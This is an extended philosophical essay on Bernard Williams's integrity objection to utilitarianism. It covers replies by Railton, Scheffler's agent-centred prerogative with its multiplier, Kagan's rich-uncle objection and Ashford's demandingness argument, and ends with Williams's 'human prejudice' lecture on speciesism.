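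Railton replies to the 1973 essay that all this bears on whether people should accept consequentialism, not on whether it is true. He thinks Williams exaggerates how much consequentialist thinking people would have to give up, but he is willing to suppose that they should give up all of it. He imagines an all-knowing demon who punishes humanity horribly whenever people fail to think like Kantians. Consequentialists would then have good reason to become Kantians, and perhaps to erase their own theory from human memory. According to Railton, the theory would still be true, and would explain why they had been right to forget it.

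People can be better off not believing something true. A patient may recover faster if she doesn't know how few people survive her illness, and her ignorance does not change the survival rate. But a moral theory, unlike a survival rate, is about what people should do. Some philosophers therefore hold that people must be able to openly recognise and teach a true moral theory without violating it. Railton replies that this requirement begs the question against consequentialists, since it exempts the act of teaching a theory from the test they apply to every other act.

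This is a good reply for someone who thinks that moral theories can be true in much the same way that other theories can. Smart cannot use it so easily, because he thinks that ultimate moral principles express attitudes. If nobody ought to have the attitude that utilitarianism expresses, it is not clear what Smart would still be defending.

The rejoinder also leaves the argument about Sidgwick mostly untouched, because Williams is asking there whether anyone could occupy the theorist's position at all. Railton gives a more useful answer elsewhere in his article. He thinks people move between more and less personal points of view, and that both help give their lives meaning. He also denies that they need to question all their commitments at once. Juan can ask whether he spends too much on train fares while taking for granted that he loves Linda and that thirsty villagers matter. An ordinary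 consequentialist may not need Sidgwick's point of view of the universe, which requires much more than this.

### Do utilitarians have to want commitments?

Railton defends commitments by arguing that people like Juan do more good than people like John, and Williams suggested that committed people may be happier. But it is hard to show that utilitarians must tell everyone to have commitments.

Utilitarians need people to want things, but it does not follow that they need people to have commitments. Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, imagined a world in which people have nothing but muzak and potatoes. If these people mildly prefer muzak to silence and potatoes to gruel, a utilitarian should clearly give them muzak and potatoes, even though none of them is committed to anything.

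It is also not certain that commitments make people happier. Many of the worst lives include a broken marriage, a failed ambition or a sacrifice for a lost cause. The people who gain most are probably those whose commitments turn out well, and nobody can be sure in advance that theirs will. Even if commitments make most people happier, some people may do more for others without them, like the unattached doctor who is free to go wherever there is an epidemic.

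A case that Fred Feldman described in 1980, for a different purpose, shows why it is not enough to answer that the world would be miserable if everybody gave up their commitments. Some adults have taken a group of children skating and promised to protect them. The adults are spread out around the edge of the pond when the ice breaks and a child in the middle falls through. They are all equally far from the child and have no time to confer. The ice is so thin that if two or more of them go to help, they will all fall in.

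If you are one of the adults and you know that none of the others will move, you should obviously go, even though it would be a disaster if everyone did. In the same way, it may be best for one person to give up commitments when nearly everyone else will keep theirs. That person can be much surer of what others will do than a skater could be about the other adults, because the rest of humanity will keep falling in love.

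This undermines part of what Juan told his friend. He said that nobody could have a marriage like his if everyone were always asking who had the greatest need. That is true, but other people's marriages will survive whatever he does, so it gives him no utilitarian reason to keep his own way of life. He also said that people who try to save the world by themselves burn out. That is relevant because it might be true of him, but it is not true of everybody and does not seem true of Ruth. Juan cannot stop loving Linda just by deciding to. But if he had never met her and were not prone to burning out, a utilitarian should have advised him to live like Ruth.

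## Extra weight for one's own projects

Railton keeps the consequentialist criterion and looks for habits of thought that will help people meet it. Scheffler (1982), in *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, changes the criterion. He thinks people are always permitted to do what would be best overall, but not always required to. On his view, Juan may well do nothing wrong when he takes the train to see Linda, and Ruth is permitted to go on doing as much good as she can.

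Scheffler calls this permission an agent-centred prerogative. Utilitarians already had arguments for letting people attend mainly to themselves. Sidgwick, for example, said that each man knows his own needs best and has the most opportunities to meet them. But a man who looks after himself on these grounds has to stop as soon as he could do more good elsewhere, whereas the prerogative lets him continue up to a limit.

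Scheffler rejects the simple arrangement of requiring people to produce the best outcome half the time and leaving them free for the other half. It would divide each person into a perfect consequentialist and a perfect egoist, which is a poor way to protect anyone's wholeness. It would also put no restraint on the egoist, so someone who ran a soup kitchen in the morning would be free to burgle houses in the afternoon.

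### The multiplier

He prefers to let people give their own interests a certain number of times more weight than anyone else's. Call this number M. Suppose the best available act would cost the agent c, compared with what she would rather do, and would bring everyone else a total gain of g. She may decline it if

M × c ≥ g.

If M is 1, she may decline only when she would lose at least as much from the act as others would gain, and the theory is ordinary consequentialism. As M grows, the theory comes closer to egoism.

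Scheffler's 1982 wording was slightly different. He said that the inferiority of the outcome the agent chooses must not exceed her sacrifice "by more than the specified proportion". Shelly Kagan, in *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?* (1984), called the passage garbled, because read literally it compares a difference with a proportion, and he suggested the version with M. Scheffler used that version in a later essay, added to the revised edition of the book. If "inferiority" means the shortfall in the total, g − c, the original condition is g − c ≤ M × c, or g ≤ (M + 1) × c, so the two versions differ only by one in the multiplier. This hardly matters, since nobody claims to know what M is, and Scheffler says that the mathematical precision is artificial.

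The agent has to pass this test against every better alternative. Suppose M is 10 and Omar would like to spend Saturday at home. If he helped at a food bank all day, he would lose 5 and others would gain 40. He may decline to do that, because 10 × 5 is more than 40. But if he helped only for the morning, he would lose 1 and others would gain 15. Since 10 × 1 is less than 15, he can't stay at home. He may leave at lunchtime, because if he stayed for the afternoon he would lose another 4 and others would gain another 25, and 10 × 4 is more than 25.

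### Jim and George with M at 10

If Jim shoots one prisoner, nineteen others live. If he may give his own losses ten times the weight of other people's, he may refuse only if shooting would mean a loss to him equal to at least 1.9 lives. He has only one life to lose, so he would have to shoot even if he knew he would die as a result.

This last result seems too harsh. Scheffler leaves open whether some sacrifices are so great that morality can never require them, but if there are any, a fixed multiplier will not protect people from having to make them. *A Non-proportional Hybrid Moral Theory* (1997) keeps the prerogative but drops the fixed multiplier.

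Jim would more likely suffer years of nightmares, which we might count as a tenth of a life. He would then have to shoot if there were twenty prisoners. If there were only two, he could refuse, because ten times his loss would equal the one life he could save. Under the prerogative, Jim should therefore probably shoot, as Williams thought, but he might be allowed to refuse if less were at stake.

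On the figures used earlier, other people gain 65 if George takes the job, and 30 of this goes to his family. Suppose working in the laboratory would make George 15 worse off. If he may give his own loss ten times the weight of other people's gains, it counts as 150, which is more than 65, so he may refuse. He could still refuse if his loss were only 6.5.

However, this treats George's children as "other people". The formula mentions the agent's interests, but elsewhere Scheffler says that the prerogative protects projects, commitments and personal relationships, and supporting his children is surely one of George's projects. If their gain of 30 counts as his own, taking the job leaves him 15 better off and the rest of the world 35 better off, so he has no permission to refuse. To have permission, he would need to lose at least 33.5 by working on the weapons, rather than at least 6.5. George's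 permission therefore depends heavily on which interests count as his, which the formula does not specify.

The prerogative does capture something Williams cared about. George can give his opposition to chemical weapons more weight than its effect on total welfare would give it, simply because the opposition is his. He does not have to argue, as Juan did, that the world is better with people like him in it.

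But the prerogative can never make it wrong for George to accept the job if accepting is the best thing he can do. Scheffler intends this, because he argues that people who choose to do what is best are not alienated from their actions, so a concern for integrity gives no reason to forbid that choice. He is right about Ruth. George, however, thinks that he ought not to work in the laboratory, not merely that he may refuse because the work would be so hard on him.

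The formula also does not depend on who caused the dilemma. Jim would need the same excuse, a loss of 1.9 lives, if a landslide rather than Pedro threatened the prisoners. Scheffler deliberately leaves out this part of Williams's argument because he objects to making people's projects depend so heavily on the state of the world, whoever brought it about. The omission may be an improvement, given how hard it was to say why Pedro's part should matter.

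### Why should anyone's own projects count for more?

Scheffler thinks a moral theory can reasonably take account of people's special concern for their own projects in at least two ways. Consequentialists can count the pain of abandoning a project among an act's bad consequences. Or a theory can free people from the demand that they always do what is best. He doesn't claim that everyone must adopt the second response.

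Kagan accepts the first response but sees no argument for the second. He says that people do not usually promote the overall good, but it doesn't follow that they may decline to. If it did, the same reasoning would soon justify egoism. He suggests two possible arguments. A demand always to do the most good might not be able to motivate people in the way a genuine moral requirement must, or commitments and close relationships might be valuable enough to give a reason to protect them. He is not sure that either would work.

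Kagan is right that a strong inclination to do something does not make it permissible. Gamblers, for example, care about the next race far more than its importance warrants. But consequentialists also need to explain why the impersonal ranking of outcomes should determine what people ought to do, and pointing out that people's own concerns are partial does not explain it.

### The rich uncle

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* distinguishes two common objections to consequentialism. The first is that it demands too much, because people must always do what is best. The second is that it permits too much, because people may kill or lie whenever that would do slightly more good. A prerogative to give extra weight to one's own projects answers only the first objection, and Kagan argues that, on its own, it makes the second worse.

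Most people think they would not have to pay $10,000 to save a stranger's life. Suppose that $10,000 is worth 1 unit to me and a life is worth 1,000. Then I may keep my money only if M is at least 1,000. But suppose I could inherit $10,000 by killing my rich uncle. Sparing him would cost me 1 unit and save a life worth 1,000, so with the same M, I may kill him. The formula compares only the sizes of the two losses and does not distinguish harm I do from harm I fail to prevent. With a smaller M, I could not kill my uncle, but I would also have to pay to save the stranger. Kagan develops a more general version of the argument in *The Limits of Morality* (1989).

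A similar problem arises in George's case. Suppose his rival takes the job and can work at an ordinary pace or at full speed. Working at full speed would add 5 to the rival's enjoyment and 40 to the expected harm. If the multiplier M is 10, his extra enjoyment counts as 50, which outweighs the extra harm, so he may work at full speed. The multiplier that lets George stay out of weapons research therefore also lets his rival do more of it.

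Scheffler says that morality need not make room for the projects of a sadist or a mercenary. Kagan replies in a footnote that the formula does not exclude any kind of project and only limits how much others may lose for each unit the agent gains.

Finding one value of M that suits every case is also hard. If M is 1,000, Jim may refuse to shoot if shooting would be as bad for him as losing 0.019 of a life. For a man who expects to live another fifty years, that is like dying about a year early. A multiplier large enough to protect people's savings would therefore let Jim refuse fairly easily, and nineteen more people would die.

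### What killing the uncle would really cost

Scheffler replies that giving up $10,000 and forgoing a $10,000 inheritance are not equal losses. People generally mind losing what they have more than they mind not getting something new. More importantly, the inheritance would come with fear, shame and self-loathing, and perhaps with prison and the loss of everyone the murderer loves. Most people would be better off without it, so they lose nothing by sparing the uncle, and there is no loss to multiply by M, however large M is. Giving $10,000 to save a stranger is a real loss, so the prerogative can let people keep their savings without letting them kill.

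This is convincing about most people, but not about a killer who feels no shame and is certain that nobody will catch him. Scheffler admits that his theory then seems to reward psychopathy, because it forbids only people with scruples to kill their uncles. He answers that some of the penalties are not feelings, and that a man without qualms may still be damaging his own life. That may be true, but it's a poor explanation of why the man must not kill his uncle, because the reason should have something to do with the uncle.

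Scheffler also points out that a general practice of killing for profit would be catastrophic, whereas a general practice of keeping one's savings, though far from ideal, would be much less harmful. This explains why a society would want a rule against murder, but the formula applies to single acts, and the comparison does not show that one secret murder would have catastrophic results. He therefore considers applying the prerogative to rules, and asking whether a ban on such killing would do enough good to justify the burden on the people it restrained. He thinks this is plausible, but does not claim to have worked out the details.

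His other suggestion is to change the prerogative so that people may give their own interests extra weight only if they harm no one in pursuit of an outcome that is less than the best. This "no-harm" version protects the uncle, whatever his nephew's feelings, and forbids the rival to speed up the research for fun. Scheffler started with a similar version in his doctoral thesis but dropped it because he thought any reason for treating harming as worse than allowing harm would also support forbidding harm that produced the best outcome. He later changed his mind. A ban on harming is easier to teach, remember and obey than a duty to prevent harm, and this is a sensible reason for drawing the line there once we have decided to let people do less than the best. That reason doesn't imply that harm is wrong when it produces the best outcome.

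The no-harm version has an odd consequence for George. Suppose he has a third option, the best of all, of taking the job and secretly wrecking the research for years at enormous personal sacrifice. He may always choose this option, and he may refuse the job if the sacrifice is great enough. But if ordinary work in the job counts as harming the weapons' victims, he may not take the job and do that work, even though this would leave the world much better off than refusing. Scheffler accepts this kind of result in an example of his own. He contrasts his version with a compromise in *The Limits of Morality* that would permit harm whenever it led to better consequences overall, even if something else would be better still.

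### Prohibitions on harming

Common-sense morality deals with the uncle more directly, by forbidding murder. Scheffler calls such prohibitions agent-centred restrictions when they apply even to acts that would produce the best outcome, and he doubts that anyone has justified them. Suppose you can stop somebody murdering five innocent people only by murdering one yourself. A restriction on murder forbids this. Its defenders may say that the duty not to harm is stronger than the duty to prevent harm, but unless they explain why, they are only repeating that you must not murder the one.

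Obeying the restriction can lead to more of the very acts it forbids. Scheffler (1985), in *Agent-Centred Restrictions, Rationality, and the Virtues*, says this has an air of paradox. Philippa Foot had suggested that the puzzle might depend on the consequentialist assumption that it always makes sense to call one overall state of affairs better than another. Scheffler replies that the puzzle comes from an everyday idea of rationality that non-consequentialists also hold.

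The paradox is less troubling if a prohibition isn't a goal. The man in Williams's example who keeps his promise, although others will then break theirs, isn't trying to minimize the number of broken promises. This seems a good answer about promises but is less obviously one about killing, since all the prisoners in front of Jim have the same interest in not being shot and he has promised none of them anything.

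Without restrictions, the prerogative still differs greatly from what most people believe. Even the no-harm version would permit a surgeon to kill a healthy patient for his organs if that would have the best results. Scheffler knows that such conclusions are hard to accept. He offers his theory mainly to challenge defenders of common sense to explain their restrictions, and consequentialists to explain why they allow no prerogative, rather than as a true account of morality.

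Restrictions would not give Williams what he wants either. A ban on making chemical weapons would explain why George ought to refuse, but it would apply equally to Ruth, who has no commitment against making them, so the explanation would not depend on George's integrity. A ban on killing would require Jim to refuse, unless it allowed exceptions when enough lives were at stake. Scheffler notes that many accounts of restrictions leave open when such exceptions apply.

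### Would a multiplier satisfy Williams?

Williams did not endorse a multiplier in 1973, and his argument that year suggests that he would have found it inadequate. Nora, who had fought the casino, would lose 15 units of good by appearing in its advertisements, and other people would gain 40. If M is 10, she may refuse unless others would gain more than 150. But even with the multiplier, she would still be treating her opposition to the casino as a quantity, which was Williams's complaint.

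Marshall makes a related criticism. He thinks Scheffler's theory would have a bystander divert a runaway trolley to save five people, killing one, but might permit her not to divert it if the one were a close friend. He thinks this permission does not help, because the theory still starts from the impartial value of her friendship and then makes an exception.

A defender of the prerogative could answer that the bystander need not calculate. The multiplier would determine what she may do, but she could leave the trolley alone simply because her friend is on the track. This is Railton's distinction again, and it works better here because she would not be acting against her own moral view, as Juan does when he boards the train. She would make the mistake Williams described only if she also told herself that morality permitted her choice.

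It's also unclear how Williams could avoid weighing altogether. He thinks Jim should probably shoot, and he would presumably think otherwise if Jim could save only one person instead of nineteen. So at some number between one and nineteen, the lives saved justify overriding Jim's horror of killing. Williams does not say what that number is, and he would probably have thought it foolish to look for a formula.

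## Which commitments deserve protection

Williams's definition requires only that a commitment be part of what a person's life is about, so a commitment does not have to be decent. Jim's horror of killing and George's opposition to chemical weapons are both decent attitudes, which makes it easy to feel that a moral theory ought to leave room for them.

Vernon has spent twenty-five years trying to keep black families out of his town. He gave up a good job to run the campaign, and nearly all his friends belong to it. When a utilitarian tells him to stop, he answers that it is absurd to ask a man to step aside from the project he has built his life around.

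Most of what Williams said about George seems to be true of Vernon too. Vernon's satisfaction is one term in the utilitarian sum, and whether it prevails depends partly on what other people want. He could not drop the campaign without turning against convictions he has acted on for most of his adult life. If nobody can reasonably demand that George turn against his convictions, it is hard to see why anyone can demand it of Vernon. This is particularly awkward for Williams, who had attacked utilitarians for counting the discomfort a prejudiced majority feels at the sight of a minority.

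### The racist campaigner

Williams can answer that he objects only to asking people to regard their commitments as one satisfaction among others, and that there are better ways of telling Vernon to stop. A utilitarian who counts every satisfaction would have to stop condemning the campaign once it had enough members for their enjoyment to outweigh the harm to the families. But hardly anyone who objects to the campaign thinks its size matters. They object to what Vernon is doing to the families, and they give him no credit for enjoying it. They can tell him so without making the demand Williams objects to.

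This answer is good but incomplete, because Vernon will find their demand as foreign as the utilitarian's. If a demand is absurd whenever it conflicts with what a man's life is about, theirs is absurd too. If theirs is not absurd, the depth of Vernon's attachment does not protect him, and depth alone cannot protect George either.

Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law and politics, gave this worry a general form in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). An objection that excused people whenever morality conflicted with their projects would rule out any morality that did not depend on which projects they happened to have. Suppose Vernon has a twin who was brought up by an aunt in another town and now coaches a football team there. It would be strange if Vernon were free to persecute his neighbours and his twin were not, just because they grew up in different houses. Which race or species a person feels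 loyal to seems similarly accidental.

Williams partly avoids the worry because his objection concerns commitments, not tastes. But people acquire commitments as accidentally as they acquire tastes, and often more so.

Williams might also accept the accident. Marshall quotes a later essay in which Williams says that all ethical value rests in people's dispositions, and that people evaluate dispositions too. On this view, those who condemn Vernon do so from dispositions that their own upbringing gave them, and they have no other basis for judging him. They can still sincerely call his campaign vile. Vernon can say the same about them, and Williams would probably have replied that no theory will stop him.

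### Harold and the pursuit of approval

Some commitments are trivial rather than wicked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrity* attributes to Williams an "identity view", on which people have integrity when they hold to the commitments that give their lives their character. The entry objects that this view sets only formal limits, because it requires a person to identify deeply with something but doesn't restrict what that is. Lynne McFall, whom the entry cites, remarks that nobody could say with a straight face that Harold shows great integrity in his single-minded pursuit of approval.

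Suppose Harold's neighbour needs a lift to hospital, but driving her there would make him miss a party where influential people might notice him. If he said he could not step aside from what his life is about, he would sound ridiculous, even if he cared about approval more than George has ever cared about anything.

Requiring self-knowledge would exclude some of these people. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, people can identify with things through ignorance or self-deception, and we are unlikely to credit them with integrity for being true to a false picture of themselves. Vernon may believe that he is protecting the town from crime. If he would give up the campaign on learning that his beliefs about black families were false, he was not quite right about what he was committed to. But the requirement would not exclude racists who know the facts and hate anyway.

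Williams doubted that integrity was a virtue, so he can also reply that Vernon and Harold have it without praising either of them. But if integrity can be worthless, it is unclear why an attack on it should count against a theory. The most likely answer is that people need some integrity to be good as well as to be bad, since a man who could not act from his own concerns could not be kind or loyal. *Integrity and Fragmentation* takes roughly this position. It argues that integrity is necessary but not sufficient for living well, and that it is necessary because unresolved conflicts in a divided life may derail a person's ethical plans.

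Christine Korsgaard hopes to derive more from wholeness than this. She discusses Parfit's example of a young Russian nobleman who plans to make a fortune and give it away. He expects to have lost his ideals by the time he is rich, so he asks his wife to promise to give the money away even if he protests. Korsgaard thinks he is treating his future self as a stranger. In her view, to be one person over time, he would have to act on a principle that his later self would also endorse on reflection, and only moral principles can unify a person in this way.

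If Korsgaard is right, Vernon is less whole than he looks. But at fifty he agrees with nearly every word he wrote at twenty-five, while many decent people have changed their minds about almost everything. David Enoch also objects that somebody could live perfectly well without being the kind of agent Korsgaard describes, and Vernon would presumably be content to do so.

### The officer and the captain

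Williams raised a harder case in his 1995 "Replies", according to *The basic moralist response to Williams' integrity objection*, an online discussion. A Nazi officer who is about to order a Jewish person's execution refuses a bribe to cancel it. People usually admire officials who refuse bribes, but a slightly more corrupt officer would have taken the money and spared the victim.

The same discussion cites David Brink's 1986 reply that people's personal outlooks conflict and that an impartial moral standard exists to regulate them. The response offered on Williams's behalf is his thesis that people's reasons depend on what they already care about. If the officer cares nothing for morality, an impartial theory gives him no reason to spare anyone. Changing his behavior would require changing what he cares about, not improving the theory. Marshall describes a similar case from Williams, in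 which a husband's deliberation gives him no reason to treat his wife well. Williams was willing to call the husband selfish, sexist and brutal, but not irrational.

This defence proves less than it seems to. A utilitarian can say that the officer ought to take the bribe even if nothing would persuade him to, much as a doctor can be right that a patient who won't listen ought to stop drinking. Williams could only answer that "ought" adds nothing to such a sentence, and many people who accept his other arguments would disagree.

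The defence does show, however, how little the officer gains from having integrity. His victim's friends can offer him a larger bribe, or shoot him if that fails, without waiting until he has a reason to stop.

The same is true of the captain in Jim's case. He may care nothing about the policy he is carrying out, in which case he could free all twenty prisoners without any loss of integrity. Or he may sincerely believe that only terror can save his country, and his conviction may go as deep as Jim's, but nothing Williams says requires Jim to respect it. Williams complains that utilitarians let the captain's project settle what Jim must do, so it would be odd to use his argument to make Jim defer to that project. If Jim could overpower the captain without endangering the prisoners, he should, even if that damaged the captain's integrity.

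Williams's objection therefore limits how a theory may ask people to regard their own projects, but does not give anyone a right to carry them out. This answers most of the worry that the objection would protect wicked people's projects, but it also means George has no right to carry out his. If his refusal will leave other people worse off, they can fairly ask what is so good about his conviction, and he cannot answer just by saying how much it means to him.

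### The charge of narcissism

Critics who call Jim self-indulgent object to his motive for refusing. A different objection is that Williams's idea of integrity is itself narcissistic. If integrity means being true to what one's own life is about, a person seems to need only to look inward to learn what is important. Other people would then matter to him only if they were part of his projects, and would otherwise be in the way.

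But most commitments are to something other than oneself, such as a daughter or a cause. The charge fits someone devoted to his own genius much better than George.

Williams's defenders add that nobody forms a self alone, because other people help shape and steady a person's desires, hold him responsible for what he does, and help him learn who he is. George may have come to oppose chemical weapons because a teacher told him about the First World War, and he may understand his view better because he has argued about it with his wife. If he had never discussed it with anyone, he might not know whether his opposition was a commitment or a mood.

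This is a convincing answer to the picture of a man alone with his projects, but it does much less to show that the projects will be good. Vernon's friends have done all this for him. They have given him his opinions, kept him to them when he wavered, and told him every week that he is brave.

It might help to think of integrity as a social virtue. On this view, a person with integrity publicly defends her best judgement about what is worth doing, and she must explain it honestly and take objections seriously. Vernon would probably avoid the families he had driven away, and so do badly by this standard. The standard gives those families a voice without adding up anyone's satisfactions. But a racist might listen politely to their objections and then go back to his newsletter.

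### A comfortable life and distant strangers

A more direct way to exclude Vernon is to say that integrity is worth having only if it does not rest on ignoring other people's strong moral claims. Ashford (2000), in *Utilitarianism, Integrity, and Partiality*, takes this as her starting point, and she turns it against much more sympathetic people. Her argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Integrity of a valuable kind cannot depend on ignoring strong moral claims.
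2. In the present state of the world, those claims are extremely demanding on any plausible account of morality, including Williams's own.
3. Any such account will find it hard to explain how people could meet these claims without a fundamental conflict with their own projects.
4. Utilitarians admit that this conflict cannot be resolved and make plain how far it compromises people's integrity, which is a strength of their theory.
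5. People could bring about a state of the world in which utilitarian obligations would not seriously conflict with their projects.

Miriam is a historian of medieval stained glass, and her life centers on her work. An insurance company offers her a job that pays $95,000 a year more, and she could give the extra money away. If we assume for illustration that a charity can save a life for $5,000, changing jobs would let her save nineteen more people every year. She would be bored, and her book on the windows of a French cathedral would never be published.

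An important difference between Miriam and Vernon is that she harms nobody by studying glass. Williams could use this difference to protect her commitment but not his, though he thought the distinction between doing harm and allowing it tended to break down in difficult cases. Ashford's first step applies to both Miriam and Vernon. If she can think of herself as decent only because she throws away every charity letter unopened, then she too is being true to a false picture of herself.

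The second step is the most controversial. Almost everyone agrees that a passer-by must pull a drowning child out of a pond, even if it ruins her clothes. The philosopher Peter Singer argued in 1972 that it makes no moral difference if the child is thousands of miles away. Williams did not go so far, but he accepted that an emergency can make a claim on anyone present. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), he wrote that we should be more concerned about suffering elsewhere, and asked what ought to count as immediate in the modern world.

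Williams also thought that Jim should probably kill one man to save nineteen others. Miriam can save the same number each year without killing anybody. Someone who agrees with Williams about Jim will find it hard to say that she may ignore those people, and a version of Scheffler's multiplier strict enough to require Jim to shoot would not excuse her for ignoring them.

Ashford's last step is to place much of the blame on the state of the world. Suppose it would cost $200 billion a year to save everyone in this kind of danger, and there are a billion people as comfortable as Miriam. If they all gave $200, she could pay her share and go back to her windows. She faces a much larger demand because most of them give nothing, so her next $5,000 will still save a life.

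This seems right, but it would not surprise Williams. He complained that for a utilitarian, other people's projects determine what the agent must do, and here a billion people's decisions to spend their money on themselves determine what Miriam must do. Jim's conflict also comes from the state of the world, since it would disappear if the captain went home. Williams wanted to know how someone who follows a given theory is supposed to think about such a conflict once they are in it.

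On that question, a utilitarian may be less able to admit the conflict than Ashford suggests. If nineteen lives outweigh Miriam's career, the calculation has an answer, and giving up her career is a loss of the same kind as paying a train fare, only larger. A utilitarian who says that this answer compromises Miriam's integrity has to explain what has gone wrong apart from the size of the loss. The utilitarian can at least say that the loss is terrible for Miriam and that people should change the world so that nobody has to bear it. But Williams would want Miriam to be able to say that she is also giving up work that no amount of good elsewhere could replace.

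### Emergencies that do not end

*Consequentialism, integrity and demandingness*, a reply to Ashford, defends a virtue-based view of moral reasons. It resists the comparison between rescuing a particular person here and now and a general duty to help humanity, and denies that the comparison shows morality to be highly demanding. People certainly experience the two differently. The passer-by sees one child and has a task she can finish, whereas Miriam will never know which nineteen people she would have saved. This difference makes her less callous than someone who walks past the pond. It is harder to believe that it weakens the claim on her, because everyone who dies for want of $5,000 is also a particular person.

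A more promising reply is to grant that the claims are as strong as Ashford thinks, but deny that this makes a utilitarian's view of commitments correct. An emergency may override a commitment without turning it into one satisfaction among others. T. M. Scanlon's remarks about promises help to explain how. If I have promised to meet you, slight inconvenience is no reason for me to stay at home, not even a small one that my promise outweighs. But if my neighbour's house is on fire, I should help her and then apologise to you.

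Suppose that setting aside a commitment would make someone worse off by 50. A utilitarian would tell her to do it if others gained 51. On the rival view, neither a gain of 51 nor one of 60 counts against the commitment at all. A gain of 5,000 may override it, but the commitment still has a claim on her afterwards. She will regret what she did and return to the commitment when she can.

In a later essay, Williams discussed a related idea, moral incapacity, which is what people mean when they say, usually as praise, that someone could not do something. He thought such an incapacity must at least withstand rewards, so offering George a higher salary would make no difference. But he conceded that ingenious coercion or brutally extreme circumstances can make almost anyone do almost anything. If George signed the contract because someone was holding a gun to his wife's head, nobody would conclude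 that he had never opposed the weapons.

Williams also does not need a fixed point at which a commitment gives way. In Smart and Williams, he discusses escalating conflicts and says that people can reliably hold back without adopting a single limit that holds whatever the threat, such as the pacifist's. This is a reasonable description of the way many people think.

Allowing emergencies to override commitments suits Jim's case, but it is much less help to Miriam. Jim's emergency lasts a few minutes, while hers will continue for the rest of her life and beyond. If $5,000 always saves a life, every payday brings another emergency, and if every emergency overrides her commitment to history, she will never be able to act on that commitment again. A doctor can leave dinner with her husband for an urgent call and still have a good marriage. But if she gets an urgent call every night, they will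 never have dinner together, and recognizing that their marriage is more than one satisfaction among others will be little comfort to him.

Miriam could compromise by staying in her job and giving away $10,000 of her present salary, which would save two people a year. But if she moved to insurance, she could give the same $10,000 on top of the extra $95,000, so changing jobs would still save nineteen more. To defend the compromise, she would have to say that there is a limit to how much of her life she must give to the emergency, even while people are still dying. Most of us believe something like this, but we also have an obvious interest in believing it.

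## Benevolent aliens who would decide humanity's fate

The suspicion that people believe what suits them applies to humanity as a whole. Nearly everyone thinks human beings matter more than other animals, a belief that favors those who hold it. Williams defended this preference in *The Human Prejudice*, a 2002 lecture at Princeton. He ends by imagining wise and fair-minded aliens who might conclude that humanity should be removed.

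### Importance to the universe and importance to us

Most Renaissance writers assumed that human beings had a definite importance in the scheme of things. Some followed Petrarch in celebrating human excellence. Luther thought people were hideously fallen, but that their fall mattered enormously to God. Williams thinks that people who feel insignificant when they consider the size of the universe make the same assumption, because they suppose that the universe rates us very low. He suspects Bertrand Russell of this. He seems to prefer the attitude of the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, who said that the size of the universe impressed him less than it did some of his friends.

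In Williams's view, Russell confused failing a test with there being no test. A man singing in the bath hasn't failed an audition, because nobody is judging him. Likewise, human beings can't be unimportant to the universe, because the universe has no point of view. Human activities can be important only from a point of view that somebody actually has, and the only one we know of is ours, from which human beings matter a great deal. People who put humans first may mean only that humans are more important *to us*, not that they are more important in absolute terms. Williams thinks it is hardly surprising that they are more important to us.

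This shows that people can favour humans without falsely believing that humans have special importance in the universe, but not that they are right to do so. A miser can also admit that his money matters only to him, and this does not justify his miserliness.

### "It's a human being"

If firefighters hear that there are human beings in a burning building, they don't need to know anything else about them before trying to get them out. Critics call this preference for human beings speciesism and say that "she's one of us" is no better a reason than "he's white". Singer, who compared the distant child with the one in the pond, is the best known of these critics.

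Williams answers that few racists have thought "he's black" was a reason for discrimination. Some discriminated without comment, while others, when they had to justify themselves, said that black people were less intelligent or less moral. These claims were at least the right kind to count as reasons, since intelligence matters for some jobs, but they were false, and people believed them because they helped keep the system going. By contrast, people openly give "it's a human being" as a reason, without further support. They could mention language, literature and technology, but it is hard to see what our having literature has to do with whether we may eat pigs. Someone might say it is simply better for literature to flourish than whatever pigs do, but that brings back the idea that some things are important to the universe. Williams adds that if evolution has produced anything amazing, it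 is the insects, which we kill with insecticide.

Singer would replace "human being" with "person", meaning a creature with some combination of self-awareness, rationality, moral sense and autonomy, and he would assess each individual for these properties. A newborn might not qualify, and someone with severe dementia might no longer qualify. Williams asks why these properties should matter when being human does not. If they matter because we value them, but we value being human too, then being human should matter for the same reason. Singer answers that persons can suffer in special ways, and that suffering is what ultimately matters.

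The Oxford bioethicist Julian Savulescu attacked Williams's argument in a 2009 chapter. He says that the difference between racism and favouring humans is an accident of history, because racists could have treated race as a basic reason that needed no support. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, quotes Savulescu at length and defends Williams, replying that Williams was describing how these attitudes have actually worked, and that Williams himself said the difference does not prove that favouring humans isn't a prejudice.

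Grau is right about what Williams says, but Savulescu's example of the racist is still a problem. Suppose Vernon stopped claiming that he was protecting his town from crime and just said, "They aren't white." He would be more honest, but his campaign would be no better. So offering a reason without supporting it does nothing to make it a good one.

Williams has a better argument in the same lecture. Oppressed people eventually speak for themselves and demand a justification, whereas other animals never will. The only question about animals is therefore how we should treat them, but a white man who thinks this is the only question about black people is already prejudiced. This distinguishes racism from caring more about people than about cows, though it does not excuse cruelty to cows. Williams says opponents of speciesism are quite often right about particular policies, and Grau finds the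 moral case for vegetarianism compelling. But the distinction no longer holds if the other species can also demand a justification.

### Is species membership arbitrary?

Savulescu also objects that being human is only a matter of chromosomes, or of who can breed with whom, and that neither matters morally in itself. He asks us to imagine discovering that half the population is made of silicon rather than carbon. Most people probably wouldn't care very much, so he concludes that species cannot be what matters to them.

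Grau answers that the silicon people would still be human in the everyday sense. People had the idea of a human being long before they knew about genes, and Williams relies on that older idea. Grau notes that Patrone's *In Defense of the ‘Human Prejudice’* (2013) also denies that Williams was using a simple biological concept. This answers the point about chromosomes well, but it makes it harder to say who is human. If we count our silicon neighbours as human because they have always lived among us and talked to us, we might one day have to count some aliens for the same reason.

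Savulescu thinks our practices show that we really care about personhood. For example, doctors remove feeding tubes from patients who will never regain consciousness. Grau doubts that this shows we place no value on those patients' lives, and he points to practices that suggest the opposite. As the philosopher Cora Diamond observed, we do not eat our dead. A corpse isn't rational or self-aware, yet most people would be horrified at the thought of eating one, even if it were hygienic.

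Savulescu was later more sympathetic to a related idea. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016), in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, imagine someone at a pier who can save either two people drowning on the left or one on the right. He may save the one if that person is his brother, but merely sharing the person's race or sex does not justify letting two people die. They conclude that people may be partial only to attachments that are valuable in some way.

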